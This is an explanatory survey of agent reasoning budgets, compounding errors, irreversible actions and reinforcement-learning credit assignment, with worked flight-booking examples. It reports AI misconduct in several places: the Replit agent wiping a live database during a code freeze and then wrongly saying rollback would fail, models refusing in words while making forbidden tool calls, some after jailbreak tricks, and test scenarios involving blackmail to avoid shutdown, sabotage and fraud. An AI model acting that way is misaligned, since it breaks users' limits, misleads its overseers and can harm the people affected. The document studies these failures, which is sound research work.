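A fixed budget can be too large for some tasks and too small for others, even for the same model. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, had GPT-4.1 judge whether small models had reasoned too much or too little. It judged that Phi-4-reasoning reasoned too much in 89% of its attempts at maths problems and too little in 62% of its attempts at GAIA questions. The model reached the 4,096-token limit on answers almost every time, so some of the GAIA attempts may have seemed to show too little reasoning only because the limit cut them off.

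Claude's current models choose how much to think. To train a model to do this well, developers need to know which thoughts it could have skipped. Zeng and colleagues found that many thoughts are unnecessary. While Kimi-K3 was working, they deleted thoughts that repeated known information or added nothing, and had the model choose its next action without them. This removed 41% of its reasoning on SWE-bench Verified, and its success rate barely changed, going from 89.0% to 89.5%. When they deleted all the reasoning, the success rate fell to 73.0%.

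A method from October 2026 looks for thoughts that an agent can skip because an earlier one still applies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, observed that a plan made at one step can guide several later actions. An agent that decides to compare three products, for example, may not need to think again before it opens the second. Their method, RACE, starts from a successful trajectory and tests each thought after the first in turn:

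1. It removes the thought but leaves all the actions and observations in place.
2. It has the model calculate how probable the original actions now are, both at that step and at every later one.
3. If none has become much less probable, it deletes the thought for good and tests the next one on the shortened record.

If ℓ with the subscript *j* is the average log-probability of the tokens in action *j* before the removal and ℓ̃ the same quantity afterwards, the method deletes the thought at step *t* only if

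$$\ell_j - \tilde{\ell}_j \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } j \ge t$$

where ε is a small threshold. The model only has to score actions that it has already taken, which is much cheaper than generating new ones to see whether they differ.

Cheng and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the shortened trajectories. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing tasks, while additional training taught it to skip thoughts that the test had identified as removable. Compared with ordinary versions of both kinds of training, the method reduced reasoning tokens by 32% on simulated science experiments, 46% on everyday apps, 62% on research questions and 80% on online shopping, with similar success rates.

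In Russell and Wefald's terms, the test is meant to identify thinking that can't change the agent's choice of action. It is based on the actions the agent took, so it can't show whether a different thought would have led to a better action. It also doesn't account for the harm delay can do. An agent trained this way may learn to skip redundant thoughts, but the training gives it no reason to cut a useful thought short when a fare is about to rise.

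To handle fast environments, Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker runs two models at once. One plans without interruption, while the other reads the latest state of the game and the unfinished plan, then chooses an action before each deadline. As time pressure rose, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the planning agent's fell from 0.92 to 0.05. The designer still has to decide in advance how much time in each step to reserve for the faster model.

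In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single model to manage its own time in two games, Snake and Frogger. They started with Qwen3-4B and made three changes to the usual reinforcement learning. First, the game kept moving during training while the model thought. Second, new observations entered the model's context in the middle of a thought, so it could revise its plan before acting on outdated information. Third, the games started slow and sped up as training progressed.

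The table shows how each change affected the score in Snake, as a fraction of the available reward. Each row includes the changes above it, and fewer tokens per game step mean a faster game.

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Observations arrive during thought | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
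| Game speeds up gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

All four versions started from the same model, so this is direct evidence that training affects how well an agent copes with time pressure. The results also show that a fast environment doesn't necessarily make thinking useless. Schneider and colleagues trained another version to act without reasoning, and their full method matched or beat it at every speed they tested.

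The skill carried over only partly to new tasks. On a version of Snake the model hadn't practised, the full method scored 0.89 in the slowest game but 0.60 in the fastest, where just training in a moving game scored 0.52.

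## Errors that build up and actions that cannot be undone

A model playing Snake might plan a turn into the wall. If it detects the error before moving, it can choose another plan from the same position, but once the snake has turned, the game is over.

Most of an agent's mistakes do less damage than that, but they still change the situation in which it makes later choices. An agent that buys a Wednesday ticket instead of a Thursday one has less money left on the card and may have given up the Friday ticket. If it hasn't noticed the mistake, it will keep planning around a Thursday booking that doesn't exist.

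### The compounding argument

According to a well-known argument, even rare errors make long tasks hopeless. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, examine a version with assumptions similar to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The argument needs four premises:

1. The task succeeds only if every step succeeds.
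2. Each step has the same probability *p* of success, however long the task has been going on.
3. The steps are independent, so an error in one doesn't affect the chance of an error in another.
4. Errors are final, because the agent never repairs them.

The probability of completing *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, it is 37%. The number of steps an agent can complete with probability *s* is

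$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% reliability per step, the agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9% this rises to about 693. Sinha and colleagues therefore conclude, more hopefully, that a tiny gain in accuracy on each step can make an agent capable of much longer tasks.

The fourth premise does much of the work. If the agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the probability of success becomes

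$$\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten (*r* = 0.9), it completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%. This is exactly as helpful as making one-tenth as many errors, provided that each repair restores everything to how it was and uses up nothing the agent will need later.

The third premise fails whenever a single misunderstanding causes many errors. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 90% of its tasks. On the other 10%, it misreads the instructions and gets one step in ten wrong. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, yet it completes 90% of 100-step tasks even if it never corrects an error.

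Real agents show some of this clustering. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes an agent built on GPT-5 and tested on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the remainder. (Consistency over repeated runs is therefore worth measuring separately from the average.)

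Long tasks look easier without the third and fourth premises, but dropping the second can make them look harder, because one error may make the next more likely.

### Imitators that drift off course

The roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how much damage this can do in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). They studied a learner that copies an expert's choices. A car that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver is an example. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, the task has *T* steps, and the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the situations the expert gets into. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

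$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

The square arises because the learner has practised only in situations the expert encountered. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of recovering from the edge. After its first mistake, the learner is in a situation it has never practised, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. There are *T* chances to make a first mistake, and each can lead to errors at up to *T* steps.

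A learner that has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong at each step, and always recovers by the next, can expect 0.1 bad steps in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. If it never recovers, it can expect 4.9 bad steps in the shorter task and 18.8 in the longer one, almost four times as many.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011, a method called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"):

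1. Train the learner on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat.

The learner now practises recovering from its own mistakes. If ε is instead its error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most about

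$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. (The full result adds a small term that depends on how the training went.) In a kart-racing game, a learner trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track, however many laps it saw. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

This kind of training can't make every mistake harmless. If the expert could recover in a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But if even the expert couldn't recover, *u* can be as large as the number of steps left, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of the task's length.

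A language model trained to continue human text also learns by imitation, and its training data contains few examples of its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning resembles DAgger in one respect, since the model learns from attempts in which it has to continue from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

### When the plan is already known

An agent can fail a long task because it planned badly, lacked some knowledge or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only this last kind of failure. They start from the example of an agent choosing a flight. The agent looks up the times, baggage rules and reviews of each option and combines them with what it has found so far. At each step, it retrieves information and then updates a running result.

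Their test reduces this to addition. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the researchers give it a word whose number it has to look up and add to a running total. The model gets all the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so it only has to carry out the plan.

All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models answered without thinking, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still having every total right by turn 15. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the test went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, whether or not that total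 was right.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the record or from the errors in it. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length explains some of the decline. But accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the record. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that another error is a likely continuation of a record full of errors.

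Larger models handled long histories better, but size did not help with errors in those histories. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed almost perfectly at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their performance fell as the share of errors in it rose.

Thinking removed this effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one of only correct answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim at success rather than at a likely continuation, or that the models may work out each turn afresh, since their thoughts didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing old turns from the record also helped models that didn't think, which gives some support to the second explanation. Telling a model to check its answers didn't fully solve the problem.

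Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. Large models without thinking couldn't handle more than six words at once. Among thinking models from 2025, GPT-5 could add up as many as 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120.

Addition is much simpler than an agent's work, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks. They also report self-conditioning on more realistic tasks, including web shopping. Removing errors from the record is riskier in such tasks. If a harness deletes the line that shows a wrong booking, the booking will still exist, but the agent will have lost its evidence that something needs fixing.

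### How long a task can agents complete?

If errors were common, constant and final, agents would fail at anything long. The best evidence that they don't comes from METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes. The agent itself is typically several times faster. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

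$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length *t* at which *P*(*t*) is one half.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

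Suppose an agent takes one step for every minute a person would need, a figure invented for illustration. A task that takes a person 27 hours then takes the agent 1,620 steps. To have an even chance of completing it, the agent can make only about one unrepaired error per 2,300 steps. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten could make one every 230 steps or so. METR's scores don't distinguish between these two agents because they generally depend on the finished result, so an agent that breaks something and fixes it in time gets full credit.

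A 50% horizon is a poor guide to tasks where failure has serious consequences. If unrepaired errors occurred at a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task would have an 80% chance on an 8.7-hour task, and a 99% chance only on a task of about 23 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

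The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the length of any one horizon. ErnestScribbler's LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

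Human completion times also don't form an even scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's older set of 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In that set, 29% of the human times were experts' estimates rather than combined measurements of successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

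More seriously, the results may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success. The people whose times serve as the human baseline are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge all of their work instead of running an automatic check.

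The November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the group's standard for an employee.

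In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, extrapolations from METR's data give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough, because the extrapolation converts scores on a different index into hours, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. But together with the results on judgement, they are a good reason not to read "27 hours" as three days of an employee's job.

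### Undoable, costly and final steps

The arithmetic of repair assumes that there is something to repair. In the flight task, this depends on the step.

| Step | What it takes to undo | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting flight B and filling in the traveller's details | Clicking "back" | Undoable |
| Exchanging the old ticket for one on B | Another exchange, at whatever fee and fare now apply | Costly to undo |
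| Cancelling the non-refundable ticket | Nothing the agent can do restores it | Final |
| Typing the card number into a fraudster's page | Blocking the card limits the damage, but the fraudster has seen the number | Final |

Whether an action can be undone may depend on when the agent takes it. US rules have long required airlines to let travellers cancel without a penalty within 24 hours of booking, or hold a fare for that long, but only when the flight is at least a week away. An agent that buys a ticket for an earlier flight may not have that protection. An action can also become impossible to undo while the agent does nothing, for instance when somebody else takes the seat it gave up.

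A few steps that cannot be undone can account for much of the risk. In the earlier example, an agent that was 99% reliable and repaired nine errors in ten completed 100 steps 90% of the time. If ten of those steps cannot be undone, the agent cannot repair its errors in them, and its success rate drops to 83%. Those ten steps produce more than half of its unrepaired errors, so extra care helps most there.

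A preview shows what an action would do before the agent commits to it. For example, the last page before a payment lists the date, the passenger and the total. Many database programs can make a change provisionally, report how many records it affects and then cancel it. A preview only helps if the agent or a person compares it with what the traveller asked for. It also can't show effects outside the program that produces it.

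Backups make it possible to undo some changes that would otherwise be permanent. An agent that copies a file before editing it can restore the old version. Any work done since the last copy is still lost, and restoring a database doesn't recall the emails the program sent in the meantime. Backups also give little protection against an agent that can delete them.

Asking a person to confirm an action takes their time and attention. Suppose an agent picks the wrong flight 3% of the time, the traveller would catch 90% of these mistakes if asked, and a wrong ticket wastes $300. Asking then saves an average of 0.03 × 0.9 × $300 = $8.10, so it is worth doing if the traveller would pay less than that to avoid the interruption. If the airline would reverse the purchase for a $30 fee, asking saves only 81 cents on average. A traveller who has to approve every click will probably stop reading the requests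 and so miss more mistakes on the steps that matter.

Some actions should be unavailable to an agent. Cao and colleagues propose writing an agent's limits in code that restricts its choices before it produces an action, instead of putting them in the prompt or filtering the output afterwards. A spending limit on the traveller's card similarly holds even if the model misreads its instructions.

### Trying an action in a world model

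When a program offers no preview of an action, an agent can use a world model, which predicts what the environment will return after that action. The prediction may be in words, images or an internal representation. The agent can compare the predicted results of several actions and carry out only one.

An agent may avoid some irreversible mistakes by predicting the result of an action before taking it. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) gives the example of agents that repeatedly buy a non-refundable flight ticket, a mistake people avoid because they can foresee losing the money. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) had GPT-4o describe what each promising click would lead to, score the descriptions and choose the click with the best score. This raised success from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. An agent that tried out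 actions on the site itself and then went back did slightly better, but that method is safe only when the agent can undo what it tries.

More recent agents didn't automatically benefit from a simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) offered one to agents that work with images. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Having the simulator, or being forced to use it, sometimes lowered performance, by up to 5%. Part of the difficulty was knowing when to simulate and how to interpret the result, so a more accurate simulator alone might not have helped. GPT-6 Astra's predictions of the patrols in ARC-AGI-3 show that a newer model can use foresight well when the rules are fixed and it can check its predictions easily, but an airline's website meets neither condition.

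Errors build up in simulation too. If a world model predicts each page correctly 95% of the time, its chance of getting ten in a row right is about 60%, because it predicts each page from its previous prediction. Simulation is therefore most reliable one or two steps ahead, which is often far enough to judge a payment or a deletion.

Even a good one-step predictor raises many false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. If one action in a hundred is harmful, only about 15% of its warnings are correct, and an agent that heeds them all will skip many useful steps. If the agent consults the predictor only before steps that cannot be undone, and one in ten of those would be harmful, about 67% of the warnings are correct.

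Developers can also use a world model to test an agent before releasing it. Liu and colleagues point out that running a new agent on real systems costs money and can cause irreversible side effects. One alternative is to take an older agent's recorded attempts and give more weight to those the new agent would have been more likely to make than the older one. But each attempt's weight is the product of one factor per step. If each factor is 1.1, the weight after 100 steps is almost 14,000, so a few attempts can determine the result.

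Their method, ADWM, instead learns from the records how the environment responds, then simulates those responses as the new agent acts. ADWM generates each observation as a whole, removing noise in stages, so one wrong token can't corrupt the rest of the page. Errors can still pass from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues report that the simulation ranks agents accurately on several kinds of task. This is useful for choosing which agent to release, but it doesn't establish that a particular purchase is safe.

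### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit and posting about it on X. After more than a week, he declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

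In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent explained that database queries had come back empty, that it had "panicked", and that it had run the command without asking. A model produces such an explanation after the event, so it isn't a reliable account of the cause, and the word "panicked" isn't evidence of a feeling. But the explanation describes a familiar sequence, in which an agent gets an unexpected result and takes a state-changing action when it should have looked again.

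The agent also wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. The deletion was hard to undo but not permanent, though Lemkin would have lost the records if he had believed the agent.

The freeze failed because it was an instruction in the conversation and nothing in the software enforced it. Lemkin complained that apps of this kind gave users no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. He pointed to Replit's existing one-click restore and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the code. Replit also began to separate the database an agent uses during development from the live one, so that an agent that misreads an empty result and runs the same command destroys only test data.

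## Why a right answer does not guarantee a right action, and how training responds

Lemkin's code freeze was part of the conversation when Replit's agent wiped the database. If a user had asked the same model in a chat whether to delete live data during a freeze, it would very probably have said no. Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for this difference between stating the right action and taking it. More information doesn't close the gap, because the model has already given the right answer or would if asked.

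### Correct calculations, wrong buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a multi-armed bandit. In this problem, each of several buttons gives a random reward around its own average, and the player tries to collect as much reward as possible in 50 presses. In a sample prompt with five buttons, red has given 0.5, green 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1 and orange −0.5, and the player hasn't tried yellow. A greedy player presses red again. A player using a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) tries yellow, because UCB adds a bonus to each button's average reward, and the bonus is largest for the buttons pressed least.

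The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write out UCB, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When the calculation was correct, it pressed the button UCB recommended 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64% for the latter). Somebody who read only the calculations would have overestimated how often the agent pressed the right button.

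The greedy habit also kept the model from learning about its options. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, it tried only 65% of the buttons, or about 25% when it answered without a chain of thought. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, its results came close to UCB's. Evidently it could choose well among buttons it had tried, but it rarely pressed one it knew nothing about.

Reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. An extra reward for pressing an untried button helped further, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Gemma2 dates from 2024, and current models explore much better, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the gap today. It still shows that a model can reason correctly and act wrongly within a single response.

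### Refusing in words while calling the tool

The gap matters more when the wrong action is harmful. Safety training has mostly taught models to decline harmful requests in words. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether six models also held back from harmful tool calls. The requests included pulling up confidential patient records, often with a trick meant to get around the model's safety training. All six models sometimes made the forbidden call but refused the request in their closing message. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the cases where it refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7%. Even with instructions to check authorisation first, the models made a forbidden call and refused in 219 cases.

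Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message after the tool calls, and in most settings they counted any call to a data tool as forbidden. A model could therefore open the records and then decline to share them. Opening patient records without permission is a breach, but it is a different failure from refusing a request and carrying it out anyway.

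Claude's reasoning provides clearer examples. A keyword search of 254 runs in which Claude made a forbidden call found 222 where it had recognised the risk and gone ahead, though the search was exploratory and the count is rough. In one run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak and wrote that it should follow proper security practices. It then tried to read four live passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The controls did stop it in that run, but Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the scenarios without them.

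A model can also look safe because it seldom uses tools. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21 to 33% for the other models. But when counting only runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in just 11 to 24% of them.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models the same harmful requests in a plain chat and with tools available. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Part of this effect may come from a difference in wording, because the prompts with tools also named the tools to use. Cartagena and Teixeira had checked for this by leaving tool names out of half their prompts, which made a significant difference for only one of their six models.

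Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found that, in four of the five, a pattern associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its chat level prevented some unsafe calls, but mainly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weakened pattern therefore explains only part of the gap.

### Advice that carried over to action

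Training on written refusals has had mixed effects on tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot that trained open-weight models on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 harmless ones paired with ordinary answers. Three combinations of model and training recipe showed evidence that the refusals carried over to tool calls while the models still handled harmless requests properly. But Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools for harmless requests as well, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

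Anthropic had more success with a different kind of text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied invented scenarios in which Claude works as an agent and could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had used chats without tools, and the researchers concluded that it hadn't prepared the model for such situations. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several kinds of example.

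| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An agent behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The agent also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The assistant advises users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice chats contained no tools, and Claude faced no dilemma in them. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about agents in situations like the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of automated tests, so it had probably learned more than how to pass these scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave,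 the trained model's misconduct rate was 19%.

The difference between 15% and 3% suggests that training works better when it includes the reasons for an action as well as the action. This might also explain why the 80 bare refusals carried over less reliably, although that pilot used different models and far less text. The scenarios cover only a few kinds of misconduct, and the problem persists elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud when working as autonomous agents.

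### Predicting an action and taking it

An agent can also draw a false conclusion from an action it has just taken. This risk arises when a model learns to act by predicting recordings of an expert. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that the risk exists even if the predictions are perfect.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from recordings of the expert, without being able to see where the prize is, finds that the opened box always contains it. This is a sound prediction, because the expert's choice reveals what the expert knew. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random. If it then applies what it learned from the recordings, it becomes certain that this box holds the prize. In symbols, it uses the first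 of these probabilities when it should use the second:

$$\Pr(\text{prize} \mid \text{open}) = 1 \qquad\qquad \Pr(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{open})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The "do" marks an intervention, which here means that the model chose the box itself, without knowing what the expert knew. Its choice is therefore not evidence about the world, although what it finds in the box is.

The same mistake could be expensive in the flight task. Suppose a model learns from recordings of travel agents who always phone the airline to confirm that flight A has a seat before they cancel the old ticket, but the recordings leave out the calls. In every recording, a cancellation is followed by a successful purchase. After the model cancels a ticket itself, it will treat the seat as certain, although the probability is still 0.7.

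This problem does not arise if the model can see everything the expert uses to decide. That may be why imitation worked so well in the bandit experiments, where a small Gemma2 model trained on 32,000 recorded runs of UCB did about as well as UCB. UCB relies only on past choices and rewards, which were also in the model's prompt.

When the expert knows something the model doesn't, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model on counterfactual errors, which compare its action with what the expert would have done. DAgger's corrections work similarly. Reinforcement learning is more direct because the model acts and receives the reward for its own action. If it keeps cancelling tickets without checking for a seat, it will find the flight full about three times in ten.

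### One score for fifty steps

Developers often use the same algorithm to train a model on answers and to train it in an environment. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used for R1, has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. If attempt *i* earns the reward *Rᵢ*, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

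where *G* is the number of attempts and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training then makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent tries to rebook the flight four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The calculation is the same whether each attempt was a single answer or a long series of clicks.

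If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing about how to succeed. Szot and colleagues show how this can limit training. Their starting model could solve 69% of a set of coding problems at least once in 2,048 tries. The best standard method they tested raised its success rate on a single try to 64%, but gave the model nothing to learn from on problems it never solved. Their own method has the model write a strategy before acting and encourages it to vary these strategies. It reached 73% on a single try, so the model had learned to solve some problems that the starting model had not solved in 2,048 tries.

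A successful attempt gives the agent a signal, but GRPO doesn't identify which steps earned it. In an attempt with 50 steps,

$$\hat{A}_{i,1} = \hat{A}_{i,2} = \cdots = \hat{A}_{i,50} = \hat{A}_i$$

When an attempt succeeds, checking the seat map before cancelling gets +1, and so does opening an irrelevant page about baggage. When an attempt fails because the agent clicks on the wrong date after 49 sensible steps, all 50 steps get −1. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

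These errors average out over many attempts, because useful steps turn up more often in the successful ones. For example, if checking the seat map raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, the agent needs about 200 attempts with the check and 200 without it before the difference clearly stands out from chance.

Reasoning models face this problem too. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that a solution to a hard competition problem can run to 30,000 tokens or more, all of which may share one score. But an agent's score also depends on events outside its control, such as whether another traveller takes the last seat.

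### Comparing steps taken from the same place

An older algorithm, PPO, deals with credit assignment by training a critic, a second model that estimates how well an attempt is going at each point. The critic is often as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced a method without a critic, called GiGPO. It looks for situations that came up in more than one attempt and compares what followed. As *SIRI* (2026) writes it, the advantage of a step is

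$$A(a_t^{(i)}) = A^E(\tau_i) + \omega\, A^S(a_t^{(i)})$$

Here *Aᴱ* is the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt, *Aˢ* is the advantage of the step relative to others taken from the same situation, and ω is the weight given to *Aˢ*.

Suppose the first three attempts at the flight task reach the same page about flight A, while the fourth takes a different route. On that page, the first attempt opens the seat map and later succeeds. The second and third cancel the old ticket immediately and fail. Ignoring any discount for delay, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, which gives step advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. With ω = 1, opening the seat map gets a total of 2.41 and each cancellation gets −1.71. Steps that no other attempt shares keep their +1 or −1.

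GiGPO depends on finding matching situations. Live web pages rarely repeat exactly, and if nothing repeats, GiGPO gives the same result as GRPO. A match can also be misleading. The version of GiGPO that *PGPO* (2026) uses treats two situations as the same if the current observations are identical, but an agent that has already cancelled its ticket may see the same page as one that hasn't.

*PGPO* also notes that the credit for a step still depends on the final result of the attempt it belongs to. If the fourth attempt had also reached the page about flight A, cancelled immediately and happened to find a seat, GiGPO would have rewarded that cancellation as much as the look at the seat map. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives step-level comparisons less weight when the results vary mainly because of what happens later. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM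 Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets the weight by how improbable the model's response was at that step. Both papers report better results than earlier methods in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Situations probably repeat more often in these environments than on a live site.

### When training makes an agent worse

An agent can also get worse during reinforcement learning. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on WebShop and three simple games: a bandit, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, where the player can slip. Training worked on WebShop, but in the games performance often rose and then collapsed. In the bandit game, the model reasoned about the options in varied ways early in training but later kept repeating the same phrases, a pattern the researchers call an echo trap.

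Before a collapse, the agent's attempts at the same task often began to earn nearly identical rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards fell sharply at training step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. The collapse didn't happen when the researchers trained only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards.

The agents also reasoned less as training went on. In Sokoban, the average thought shrank from 307 tokens to 90, and a model trained without thoughts did about as well. R1-Zero's thoughts grew longer under a similar reward for correct answers, so rewarding only the outcome doesn't always discourage reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that good reasoning earned no more reward than bad reasoning because their agents could succeed in such simple games by trial and error. The agents in most of the games were also small, with half a billion parameters,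 and larger ones may behave differently.

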